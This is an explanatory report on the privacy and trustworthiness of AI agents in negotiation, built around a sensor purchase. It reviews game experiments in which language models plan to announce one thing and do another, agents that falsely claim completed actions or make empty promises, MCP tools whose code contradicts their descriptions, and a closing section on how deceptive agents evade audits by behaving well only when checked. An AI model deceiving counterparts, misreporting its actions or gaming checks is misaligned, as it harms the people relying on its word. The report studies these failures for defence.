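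Average scores ranged from 3.49 slots for Llama 4 Maverick to 19.18 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zou and colleagues consider their measure a lower bound, because a separate model that read the same messages found more leakage. But only 52.8% of the agents' reported belief changes were in the right direction, barely better than chance. The score counts correct changes without subtracting wrong ones, so some of the measured leakage may be lucky guessing.

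The agents also passed on what they had heard. A keyword search of an earlier set of 36,858 messages found 6,971 that discussed a third agent's availability. Agents stated exact costs in 797 messages, although their instructions prohibited this. Such instructions may help only a little. In *MAGPIE* (2025), telling agents which facts were private reduced the share they leaked in negotiations by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

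Revealing less has a drawback too, since fewer meetings may get scheduled. Zou and colleagues also tested simple programs that exchange messages in a fixed format. In games where every appointment cost the same to move, a program that revealed all its costs scheduled every meeting and leaked 12.4 slots, measured on a different scale from the one used for language models. A program designed for privacy leaked nothing but scheduled only 45.8% of the meetings.

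*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes the decision about what to reveal away from the language model. Each item in a database carries an access rule, and an ordinary program encrypts everything the agent sends so that only people covered by the rule can read it. In 914 test scenarios, the agents did their task correctly about 84% of the time, and the private data stayed private every time. The perfect privacy score follows from the design, provided somebody has labelled the data correctly. The 84% overstates how well the agents did, because the total appears to count the same 144 scenarios four times, once for each kind of mistake. In the other 338 scenarios, the agents succeeded about 63% of the time.

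They succeeded in only 10% of the 34 scenarios about leaks during scheduling and negotiation. In one example, an assistant turns down a time by saying that its principal is meeting Dr. Smith. Karthikeyan and colleagues report no results without encryption, so the figures do not show how many of these failures would have exposed a secret.

Encryption cannot hide an offer from the counterpart that has to consider it, and a series of offers can reveal a limit the agent never states. Suppose the buyer's agent raises its bid in ten equal steps from 8 euros to its ceiling of 12. If the supplier's agent knows that there are ten equal steps, it can calculate the ceiling from the first two bids, 8.40 and 8.80, by adding eight more steps of 40 cents to the second.

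Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations with secret budgets between 2,000 and 8,000 dollars. Prediction programs trained on past negotiations estimated the budget to within 300 dollars in 82 to 83% of cases. Adding random amounts to the offers, larger at the start and smaller towards the end, cut this to between 33 and 40%. However, the share of negotiations ending in a deal also fell, from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. The programs were trained only on offers without the random amounts, so an attacker that expects randomness may do better.

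### Repeated questions

A threshold proof reveals a single yes or no, but a counterpart that can choose the threshold and ask again can narrow down the hidden number. In Gopalakrishna's example, a trading agent places an order for 7.35 million dollars. The risk agent might know at first only that the amount is between 0 and 10 million.

1. It asks for a proof that the amount is at most 5 million. The trading agent cannot give one, so the amount must be higher.
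2. It asks about 7.5 million and receives a valid proof.
3. It asks about 6.25 million and receives none. The amount is therefore between 6.25 and 7.5 million.

Each answer halves the range. Ten questions narrow it to less than 10,000 dollars, twenty to less than 10 dollars, and thirty to a single cent, because 2^30 is slightly more than the 10^9 cents in the range. Every proof is correct and reveals only its own answer. At the speeds Gopalakrishna measured, the computation for all thirty would take less than half a second.

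Gopalakrishna's gateway prevents this search because its signed predicates fix the cap in advance, but a fixed threshold may not fit the deal. Suppose buyers' agents can prove only that their limit is at least 50,000 or at least 75,000 euros. The manufacturer, whose limit is 60,000, can prove that it is at least 50,000, but the supplier needs assurance that it is at least 52,500. More thresholds would make the proofs more useful but also reveal more. Limiting the number of questions helps less than it seems to, since five freely chosen questions can still narrow the range to one thirty-second of its original size.

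Repeated queries also defeat private set intersection (PSI) when the items are easy to guess. The earlier example had 3,432 possible combinations of delivery week, payment period and shipping term. If the supplier's agent accepts lists of up to 100 items, the buyer's agent can test every combination in 35 queries.

Returning only the number of matches slows an attacker's probing but does not stop it. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) shows how an attacker can learn the most from a few queries. Suppose a buyer's agent has two queries to find out which of eight payment terms a supplier accepts. The first contains all eight terms and returns three matches. If the second contains four terms, the agent learns the status of about 0.57 terms on average. If it contains only two, the average rises to 0.93, because zero or two matches would settle both terms.

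Jiang and colleagues describe three defences. The supplier can cap the number of queries, but with a cap of 15 a day, for example, the buyer's agent with 35 queries would still finish on the third day. The supplier can withhold results below a minimum size, but then an honest buyer with a small overlap gets no answer either. It can also add random noise, which is acceptable to a buyer that wants to know roughly how many of 40 components a supplier stocks, but not to one that needs to know whether the supplier accepts 30 days to pay.

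The answer to a single question can also reveal something the asker isn't allowed to know. In an example from Karthikeyan and colleagues, Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She may see either number, but which one she gets shows her whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. Their software therefore restricts each result by the access rules of every item used to calculate it. This would also block harmless averages, so someone has to approve special tools for them.

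Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, propose a budget for disclosures. Software estimates how much each new message would add to what the recipient can already infer from earlier ones, and keeps a running total. If a message would exceed the budget, the software passes the task to a trusted broker, refuses it or asks the user. Some legitimate requests therefore fail or interrupt the user, and if the software underestimates what a recipient can infer, the messages can reveal more than the budget allows.

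Query caps and budgets work only if the agent can recognise who is asking. A buyer that creates a new identity for every query, or pools its answers with other buyers, can avoid them.

### Who asked what, and when

Gopalakrishna acknowledges that the gateway and anyone watching the network can see which predicate an agent uses, when and how often. A burst of order-limit checks shows that a trading desk is active, even though the proofs hide every amount. In the sensor purchase, a rival might notice the manufacturer's agent requesting waterproofing certificates from five sensor makers in one week and guess that the manufacturer is planning an outdoor product. The predicate itself may also contain a secret. For example, a request to prove a limit of at least 52,500 euros for 5,000 sensors reveals the supplier's price of 10.50 euros each.

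An encrypted connection hides the predicate from the network, but not from the gateway, and it does not hide the timing. Gopalakrishna suggests three further remedies without testing them:

- Batching: the agent collects its requests and sends them together, perhaps once an hour. An hour's delay is acceptable for an order of sensors but not for a payment of a few cents.
- Padding: the agent adds dummy requests so that the traffic always looks the same. Both sides then pay for computing that serves no other purpose.
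- Private information retrieval: the agent fetches a record without the database's operator learning which one. The server usually has to process every record for each request, because skipping some would show that the agent didn't want them.

Unlinkable credentials, such as those based on BBS signatures, keep two suppliers from discovering that they dealt with the same buyer. They also keep a supplier from recognising a reliable customer or an agent that has already asked many questions. Some anonymous credentials limit repeated questioning by allowing a fixed number of uses per day and exposing a holder only if it exceeds that number. This works only if the issuer gives each company a single credential. An agent that always connects from the same network address remains recognisable whatever credential it uses.

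### Who learns the result first

Speaking first can be a disadvantage even in a friendly conversation. In the scheduling games, Zou and colleagues found that the agent that spoke first about a meeting leaked 4.71 slots, compared with 3.78 for the others, and did not get a better schedule.

The agent that gets the result of a cryptographic protocol first has an advantage. In the basic version of PSI, the buyer's agent could learn which delivery weeks suit the supplier, quit without sharing the result, and use the information in talks with a competitor.

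Cryptographers call an exchange fair if either both sides get their result or neither does. In 1986, Richard Cleve proved that two parties cannot guarantee this for every computation just by exchanging messages. Neither side knows the result before the first message and both know it after the last, so some message in between gives one side a better idea of the result than the other has, and that side can stop there. For a joint coin toss, Cleve showed that more messages can shrink this advantage but never eliminate it.

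Some computations are exceptions. In 2008, Dov Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell published a fair protocol for finding which of two numbers is larger, which the sensor agents could use to compare floor and ceiling. But the protocol needs more rounds as the number of possible values grows. For prices in cents up to 20 euros, it would need roughly 2,000 rounds.

A simpler solution is for both agents to send their halves of the exchange to a trusted third party, which releases them only when it has both. The third party charges a fee, knows who is dealing with whom, and could favour one side. In optimistic protocols, the agents exchange directly and call the third party only if one of them stops partway through. Most deals then never involve it, but both companies still have to agree on someone they trust.

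Gradual release works without a third party. The agents first exchange encrypted results, then take turns revealing their 128-bit keys one bit at a time, with a proof that each bit is correct. If the supplier's agent stops after receiving 100 bits and sending 99, it has about 268 million possible keys left to try and the manufacturer's agent has twice as many, so both can finish quickly. If it stops after 20 bits, neither can find the other's key. The method needs many more messages, and it favours the side with more computing power, because at some point in the exchange a company with a data centre can find the rest of the key and a company with a laptop cannot.

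### When silence counts as an answer

An agent can protect a secret by refusing to prove anything about it. But if a proof would be easy to produce, the counterpart may take a refusal as a sign that the agent is hiding something unfavorable.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to know how long a supplier's sensors last. Three types of supplier are equally common, and their sensors are worth 12, 9 and 6 euros to the manufacturer. Each supplier knows its own type and can prove it for free. The manufacturer pays what it expects the sensors to be worth.

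1. If nobody proves anything, the manufacturer pays the average, 9 euros. The best supplier can earn 3 euros more by proving its quality, so it does.
2. A silent supplier must now be one of the other two, and the price for silence falls to 7.50 euros. The middle supplier can earn 1.50 more by proving its quality, so it does too.
3. Only the worst supplier is still silent, and the manufacturer pays it 6 euros.

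The worst supplier has revealed its quality without proving anything, and the other two can no longer keep theirs private. Economists call this unravelling. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) traces the argument to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Unravelling can also expose buyers' price ceilings, which the cryptography is meant to hide. If buyers' agents can prove upper limits, a buyer that can pay only 10.50 euros will prove it to get a lower price. Suppliers then expect a silent buyer to have a higher ceiling, so a buyer with a ceiling of 11 euros proves that as well. Eventually only the buyers with the highest ceilings stay silent, which identifies them. In practice, suppliers have reason to doubt such proofs, because the manufacturer could sign a mandate for 10.50 euros today and replace it with one for 12 tomorrow.

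The argument depends on proof being free. A zero-knowledge proof takes milliseconds, but the laboratory test behind it may be expensive. If a durability test costs the supplier 2 euros per sensor, the best supplier still pays for it, because it keeps 10 euros instead of the 7.50 it would get by staying silent. The middle supplier would keep only 7 euros after paying for the test, so it stays silent.

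Silence is also less damaging to a supplier when some suppliers have an innocent reason for it. Suppose half of the suppliers of each type lack the software to prove anything. The average silent supplier's sensors are then worth 8.25 euros, so the worst supplier can stay silent and earn 2.25 euros more than its sensors are worth. This protection disappears as the software spreads. Even then, silence hurts a supplier only if the manufacturer's agent notices that a proof is missing and draws the right conclusion.

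Finally, the manufacturer must be able to reward every improvement in quality. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that unravelling can fail if the manufacturer can only choose whether to buy. At a fixed price of 8 euros, the manufacturer would buy from a supplier of unknown quality, because the sensors are worth 9 euros on average. The best supplier has no need to prove its quality to make the sale, so the worst supplier can stay silent too. Full disclosure is also possible at this price if the manufacturer treats every silent supplier as the worst type.

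When a buyer has three choices, a seller can gain from a vague but true statement. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the product if it expects a quality of at least 0.5, and adds an accessory if it expects at least 0.75. The seller earns half as much from the product alone as from both. The seller does best by making the same statement whether quality is between 0.25 and 0.3125 or above 0.6875. The average quality across these two ranges is exactly 0.75, so the buyer takes both items even when the product is poor. Zero-knowledge proofs suit this tactic because they can show that a number lies in one of two ranges without revealing which. The buyer can prevent it by choosing the predicate the seller must prove.

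Companies can limit unravelling by agreeing on a fixed set of proofs. If the only permitted durability proof has a threshold that both the best and the middle supplier pass, the manufacturer pays either of them 10.50 euros per sensor, and the difference between them stays secret. But the best supplier then gets 1.50 euros less than each sensor is worth, and if each one costs 11 euros to make, it will stop selling them to this manufacturer. It could also offer a proof outside the agreed set, so the agreement works only if the manufacturer ignores such offers.

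## Whether agents do what they declare

The supplier cannot prove that it will keep the design files to itself, so the manufacturer's next best evidence is how often agents have done what they announced. Some researchers have put language models into games where a player can gain by breaking a promise. Others have compared the declared behavior of websites, crawlers and software tools with their actual behavior.

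### Announcements that researchers assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues defined the gain from breaking a promise and also tested nine models in six games for three to five players. Each model received the rules, the action it had supposedly announced, and the other players' announcements, then privately chose what to do. Each game lasted one round, so a breach had no later consequences. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

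"Promise" is a strong word for these announcements, because the researchers assigned them. They tested every possible combination, including some that no sensible group would announce. In one game, three players each take up to five fish from a lake. If they take more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose all three have announced four fish, and the other two players take four. If the model also takes four, the total is 12 and nobody gets anything. If it takes one, it keeps that fish and the others get four each, so everyone is better off when the model departs from its assigned announcement.

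The models were also instructed to maximise their own payout and were given no reason to keep their word. The experiment therefore shows that an announcement alone hardly restrains a model with such instructions. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that ignores an assigned announcement would probably also ignore one it chose itself.

The overall figure also mixes harmless breaches with harmful ones. Models broke their declarations in 72.9% of cases where they could gain without hurting the group, and in 38.4% of cases where their gain came at the group's expense. Selling a customer's design files is a harmful breach.

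A low rate of broken promises doesn't prove that an agent is honest. In the three-player version of one game, Qwen3-30B passed up a harmless gain in 81% of scenarios, while GPT-5 never did. Qwen3-30B also gave the least consistent answers when the researchers repeated a question. It may have kept more promises because it was worse at working out when breaking them would benefit it.

In most breaches, the model's stated reasons did not acknowledge that it was departing from its announcement. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasons for 20,428 breaches on a scale from no awareness to strategic awareness, and most scored low. The instructions asked for only brief reasoning, so a model that did not mention its promise may still have considered it. Either way, a supplier that searched its agent's reasoning for words like "deceive" would miss most breaches.

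### Announcements that models wrote themselves

Three months later, much of the same team let the models make their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five. The groups played the same six games for 10 rounds each. A round worked like this:

1. Each agent wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would announce.
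2. The agents made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones.
3. Each agent privately chose its action.
4. The agents saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated how far they trusted each other.

The 126 combinations of game and group, run 20 times each, produced about 126,000 agent-rounds. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups that used a single model.

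| Game | Conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, so ordering an expensive dish costs the others money | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | The bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the players go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | The lake collapses if the players take too many fish | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
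| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must volunteer or everyone loses | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | Everyone shares the pool, including those who pay nothing in | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | The reward depends on whoever makes the least effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The rates run from 0% for Claude in Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama in El Farol Bar. The paper's results show that these extremes come from different models, although its text attributes both to "the same model". Even so, a single model can vary widely between games. Llama kept about nine in ten announcements about fishing and almost none about going to the bar. So if a supplier's agent has kept its delivery promises for years, that is only weak evidence of how it will treat confidential files.

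In about 79% of the breaches in these groups, the agent had already written in its private plan that it would announce one thing and do another. The share was close to 100% for GPT and Llama in Diner's Dilemma, but only 4.5% for GPT in Volunteer's Dilemma, where GPT usually departed from its plan after hearing the others. The private plan is the agent's own account and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The instructions also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

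Some planned breaches did no harm. In Diner's Dilemma, everyone earns 3 points if all five order the cheap dish and 2 points if all order the expensive one. The Llama and GPT agents had almost the same breach rates. But the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they averaged 2.99 points, while the GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00.

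The harm was clearest when different models played together. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 points per round in Diner's Dilemma, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, as if the announcements were binding, while the others treated announcements as non-binding. Llama did worse when it announced last, and the gap remained after ten rounds.

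However, Llama did not always lose. Two Llama agents alongside three GPT agents earned 4.38 points each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. The outcome depends on the mix of models, so testing each model alone would not predict it.

The sensor agents could similarly misunderstand each other over a phrase such as "week 12 is confirmed". The manufacturer's agent might cancel its talks with other suppliers when the supplier's agent meant only that the week was currently free. The companies can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which messages are binding. *When Agents Lie* leaves to future research whether explicit instructions of this kind would close the gap between what agents declare and what they do.

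### When agents kept their announcements

Playing repeated rounds made some announcements more reliable. In Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% to 5% in Public Goods but rose from 10% to 33% in Volunteer's Dilemma.

More honest announcements did not necessarily lead to more cooperation. The Claude agents still ordered the expensive dish but stopped announcing the cheap one. In Public Goods, the GPT agents' payoffs settled at about 5 points, which is what each player gets when nobody contributes. If the supplier's agent learned honesty in this way, it might still sell the files but stop promising to protect them, so the manufacturer would at least know to look for another supplier.

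Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is easier to explain, because a player gains nothing by breaking its word when the others keep theirs. Each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If everyone has announced an effort of 5, an agent that keeps its word earns 5 points, and one that drops to 4 earns only 4. GPT and Llama still broke some announcements, mostly in the early rounds.

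Reputation can give agents a reason to be honest when the game provides none. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where 30 merchants' agents wrote product listings. Each agent knew some of its product's true features and could see its rivals' listings. Even when the agents were told to be honest, 63 to 80% of the features they added were false. Rewording the instruction helped little.

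The researchers then had the marketplace lower a merchant's rating when buyers complained too often, which also reduced its sales. This barely changed the agents' behaviour unless the software also gave an agent a short instruction, after its rating fell, to reconsider what might have reduced its sales. The instruction did not mention honesty. If the agent kept it in memory, false additions fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the memory, the agents went back to inventing features as soon as their rating recovered.

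So a penalty works on a language model only if the model connects the penalty with its own conduct. The four models in this experiment, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, are old, and newer ones may make the connection without a note.

The penalty also depends on buyers noticing that they have been misled. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the marketplace tolerates a complaint rate of 7.5%. If 60% of misled buyers complain, a merchant exceeds the limit by misleading more than about 4.5% of its buyers. If only 10% of misled buyers complain, it can mislead half of its buyers without a penalty. A manufacturer whose files have leaked may never find out, so complaints would do little to deter the supplier.

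### Promises that an agent has no means to keep

An agent can also break a promise because it was never able to keep it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that promises to remind the user tomorrow but runs only when the user writes to it. Anyone who knows the agent's configuration, meaning its tools and the conditions under which it runs, can tell in advance that no reminder will come.

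A promise can be empty for three reasons, and each could occur in the sensor purchase:

- The agent lacks a tool. It promises to email the test report but cannot send email.
- The agent will not be running at the right time. It promises to report any free delivery week, but nothing will start it when one comes up.
- The promise depends on someone else. The agent says that an engineer will call, but it has no way to contact the engineers.

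Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests to do something later to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models had no tools and no information about when they would run. In this setting, 45.9% of replies failed. Most of these contained an empty promise, but 8.7% of all replies falsely claimed that the agent had already done something, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger and more recent model, failed in 4.4% of its replies. It usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. None of its 5,860 replies across all the settings falsely claimed that it had done something.

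GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, so its low failure rate should be read with some caution. The researchers compared the automatic labels with 400 human labels. The automatic labels caught 92% of the failures that people found, but people considered 31% of the flagged replies acceptable. If all of these disagreements are counted as false alarms, and no missed failures are added, the smaller models' failure rate is still 31.5%.

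The choice of requests matters at least as much. The researchers wrote more than half of them from templates, and these caused the most failures. Requests from a collection of customer-support messages, which were the closest to commerce, led to failures in only 12.0% of replies.

Giving the agent the right tool helps but does not solve the problem. With a scheduler available, the smaller models still failed in 14.8% of replies. Of the promises that needed a tool, they made 7.6% without using it. This figure excludes replies that mainly asked for missing details. Such failures can be detected immediately because the record of the agent's actions contains no call to the scheduler.

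The researchers tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Effect when a scheduler is available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% of replies fail |
| Tell the agent what it can do after the conversation | 25.0% | No fewer failures |
| Also instruct it to use the right tool or decline | About 5% | 4.4 points fewer failures, but 8.8 points more needless refusals |
| Check each reply and rewrite those that fail | About 3% | 12.5 points fewer failures and 0.8 points more needless refusals |

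Rewriting replies gives the best results, but the same software selected the replies to rewrite and checked whether the new ones passed, which probably makes rewriting look more effective than it is. Rewriting also doesn't make the agent do more, so an agent that failed to schedule a reminder just stops promising one.

The manufacturer normally cannot see how the supplier has configured its agent. If the supplier used an enclave and the attestation covered the agent's tools, the manufacturer could check. It might find that an agent promising to delete the files has no access to the folder that holds them. But if the agent does have access, the configuration shows only that it could keep its promise.

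An agent may also be wrong about whether a promise still applies. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with several people, smaller models kept a promise even after the person owed it had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models also resumed a promise at a bystander's request. Telling the models that only the person owed a promise can release them from it corrected much of this. Without such a rule, the supplier's agent might stop treating the files as confidential because a freight company in the same conversation said it could.

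### Website policies and crawlers

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a W3C standard from 2002, let websites declare their privacy practices in short codes for other software to read. Internet Explorer blocked certain cookies if the codes were missing or described practices the user had not accepted, but it could not check whether a site followed the practices it declared.

In 2010, Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor, Aleecia McDonald and Robert McGuire of Carnegie Mellon University collected the codes of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about one in three. Thousands of sites used identical invalid codes that other people had recommended as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. Google and Facebook sent sentences stating that they had no P3P policy instead of codes. Internet Explorer ignored any code it didn't recognise, so it accepted the cookies.

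The one-in-three figure covers only errors visible in the codes, so a valid policy could still have been false. P3P failed partly because a site that truthfully declared tracking could lose its cookies, while one that sent nonsense kept them. The manufacturer would also give suppliers a reason to lie if it rejected every supplier that admits to sharing files with subcontractors and accepted every supplier that denies it.

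With robots.txt, the website sets out rules for visiting agents, instead of the agents declaring their own intentions. The file lists which pages crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may read and how long they should wait between requests, but crawlers can ignore it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 crawlers that identified themselves on 36 university websites over 40 days. On one busy site, they used three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers for search-engine marketing obeyed most often, and those for search engines were among the least compliant. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file.

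A crawler that ignores robots.txt breaks the website's rule, but it breaks a promise only if its operator has said it would obey. Kim and colleagues cite a small study in which seven AI crawlers visited a test site. The operators of six had promised that their crawlers would obey robots.txt, and all six did. The seventh crawler did not obey, but its operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise. This is encouraging, but six crawlers are too few to rule out frequent breaches. Even if almost 40% of such crawlers broke their operators' promises, a sample of six would include none that did about one time in twenty.

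Operators also differ on whether robots.txt applies when an AI assistant fetches a web page to answer a user's question. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that the programs OpenAI and xAI use for this did not honour the file. OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" because a person starts the request, so its program does what the company has declared, although a website owner may dislike it. Anthropic says its programs respect the file even in this case, and xAI's documentation doesn't address it. The manufacturer should likewise read what a supplier has declared and not assume that the supplier has accepted the usual rules.

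Some apparent breaches come from impostors. Kim and colleagues found signs that other programs had used the names of generally obedient crawlers. A digital signature on each request would expose this but would not help with a program that gives no name. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a US dispute between a retailer and the developer of a shopping agent that did not identify itself as an AI agent. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted the retailer's preliminary injunction against the agent.

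The penalty for ignoring robots.txt is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues say the file is not legally binding, while *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research suggesting that violations may have legal consequences. A confidentiality agreement between two companies is much easier to enforce, provided the manufacturer can prove a breach.

### What tools declare and what their code does

Agents rely on similar declarations when they use outside tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers tools with short written descriptions. The language model chooses a tool by its description and cannot see the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers.

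Their software collected each tool's description and the relevant parts of its code. It then used a language model to check whether they matched and, separately, whether they conflicted. If the two answers disagreed, the model produced a final answer based on both sets of reasons. The software found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Another 11.3% had no description. Of the servers, 35% had at least one mismatched tool, so an agent that uses several servers is likely to encounter one.

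To estimate the software's error rate, the researchers checked 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had cleared. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the cleared ones (2.5%) had a mismatch. The paper reports that the software finds 97% of mismatches, but this applies only to a sample in which half the tools were flagged. In the full collection, the software cleared about 15,100 tools. If 2.5% of those have a mismatch, it missed nearly 400 and found only about 83% of all mismatches. The total would then be around 2,200, or 13% of the tools with descriptions.

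About three-quarters of the mismatches concerned what the tool was for. The commonest kind, at 35.4%, was a description that promised more than the code could do. The other quarter were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. Several examples would be serious in a purchase:

- A trading tool promised to ask for the user's approval before each order, but submitted orders without asking.
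- A tool that claimed to convert PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside service.
- A tool that was supposed only to repeat a message also returned a secret key.

If the supplier's agent used the second tool to read the design files, it would send them to a stranger while its operator believed the files had never left the building. Agent cards carry the same risk because the people who write them are also describing their own agents.

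*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined a larger collection of 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 cases where a description gave the wrong meaning for one of a tool's inputs. In a negotiation, such an error could lead an agent to treat a price per thousand sensors as the price of one.

### Carelessness and deceit

A false description does not show that its author meant to mislead anyone. *From Docs to Descriptions* attributes the wrong input descriptions to developers who write the code first and the documentation as an afterthought. The tool study did not assess intent, but some of its examples suggest carelessness. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Nobody benefits from that mismatch, and someone most likely copied the description from another tool.

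Other patterns are harder to interpret. 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the mismatches, and servers with several mismatches tended to repeat the same kind. Either bad habits or dishonesty on the developer's part would produce this pattern. Exaggerated descriptions also bring a tool more users, whether or not the author exaggerated on purpose. An administrator who copied a recommended P3P code may not have known what it meant, but whoever designed the code to get around the browser's check did.

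The strongest evidence of deceit comes from the games, because the researchers could read the agents' plans. An agent that writes "announce the cheap dish, order the expensive one" has planned to mislead the others, even if it was following an instruction to maximise its payout. Outside a laboratory, a counterpart rarely sees such a plan, but it can look at who benefits from the error, whether the operator corrects it after a complaint, and whether anyone tried to hide it.

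The manufacturer loses just as much from a careless upload as from a deliberate sale of its files, but the two require different precautions. Software that compares descriptions with code can find many honest mistakes, and most honest developers will fix them. A dishonest supplier can adjust its code to pass the check, as it could with a public guardrail.

### From games and audits to a purchase

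These figures count decisions in the games, websites in the P3P study and tools in the MCP study. None of this research followed a confidential file through a commercial deal, so the figures do not give the probability that a supplier's agent will leak design files.

The games let researchers set exactly what an agent gains from a breach, and change the group or the number of rounds while keeping the rest the same. But the agents risked only points and were told to put winning first. A real supplier could lose a customer or a lawsuit and might tell its agent to respect confidentiality. But a rival might also offer far more than a few points, and the breach might stay hidden, whereas players in the repeated game saw every action after each round. The breach rate in commerce could therefore be higher or lower than in the games. The models in both sets of games also have newer successors, which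 may behave differently.

Audits cover real systems whose operators have real interests, but they can detect only conduct that leaves a trace outsiders can inspect, such as a request in a server log or published code. The crawler study counted crawlers that identified themselves, so it probably missed some of the worst offenders. The tool study covered only Python servers whose code the researchers could read, and a supplier's private software might be better or worse maintained. If the supplier copies the design files to a memory stick, that may leave no trace.

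The results are more useful for deciding which promises to rely on. The manufacturer should be careful when breaking a promise would be profitable, even if the agent has kept many easier ones. The manufacturer should also ask whether the agent has the tools to do what it says.

The manufacturer can also run its own small audit. It could send each prospective supplier a harmless drawing with one slightly different dimension, then watch for those dimensions in rivals' products or quotations. If one turned up, the manufacturer would know which copy had leaked, though perhaps not whether the cause was theft, carelessness or a sale. It would learn much less if none turned up, because a supplier might protect a worthless drawing and sell a valuable one.

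## How a deceptive agent can pass the checks

A supplier that protects only the test drawing still passes the manufacturer's audit. The manufacturer cannot observe the supplier's intentions, so it has to infer them from results like this. A pass makes honesty more likely only if honest suppliers pass more often than deceptive ones. A deceptive supplier therefore looks for a way to pass while remaining free to cause harm, and it can do so without breaking any cryptography.

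Suppose the supplier in the sensor purchase has decided from the start to sell the files to the manufacturer's rival. It could use any of five openings:

| Opening | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| The statement is true but beside the point | It proves that its sensors are waterproof |
| Conduct changes after the check | It runs the reviewed program during the check and a different one afterwards |
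| The check does not govern the harmful action | Its attested program deletes the files, and an employee sells the factory's copy |
| A new identity replaces a discredited one | It returns under another name after the leak comes out |
| The agent behaves well only when it recognises a check | It protects the test drawing and sells the real files |

Seals of approval for websites illustrate the first opening. In the 2000s, TRUSTe certified websites that met its privacy requirements. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, describes a certified free-gift site whose privacy policy allowed it to share visitors' email addresses. Giving the site one address led to 485 emails a week. TRUSTe's requirements did not limit how many emails a site could cause, so the seal was accurate, but a visitor who took it as a sign of a decent business was mistaken. A supplier can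 similarly present a valid proof about a number that doesn't match its records, a correct comparison of lists that contain terms it won't honour, or an attestation for a guardrail it has learned to defeat.

Software developers call one form of the second opening a "rug pull". Budzyn and colleagues describe an attacker who offers a useful and harmless agent, waits until others have approved it, and then changes how it behaves. Users can approve only a version with a specific hash and review each update before accepting it. This works for programs, but the supplier's plans can change while its software stays the same, for instance when the rival makes an offer.

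The third opening is hard to avoid because the supplier has other computers, telephones and staff.

### Replaceable identities

A bad reputation deters a supplier only if the supplier cannot easily escape it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large group of strangers who meet in pairs, play the prisoner's dilemma, and can change their names for free. Nobody can distinguish a real newcomer from a cheat who has returned under a new name, so established players have to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, badly enough that cheats gain nothing by starting again. Friedman and Resnick call accepting this treatment "paying dues". They prove that if players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation.

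In the sensor purchase, a new supplier might have to accept a lower price. In the model, this works better than a small trial order because the manufacturer gains what the newcomer loses, while a small order leaves both worse off. However, a discount does not limit the damage if the newcomer sells the files. An entry fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude an honest newcomer with little money.

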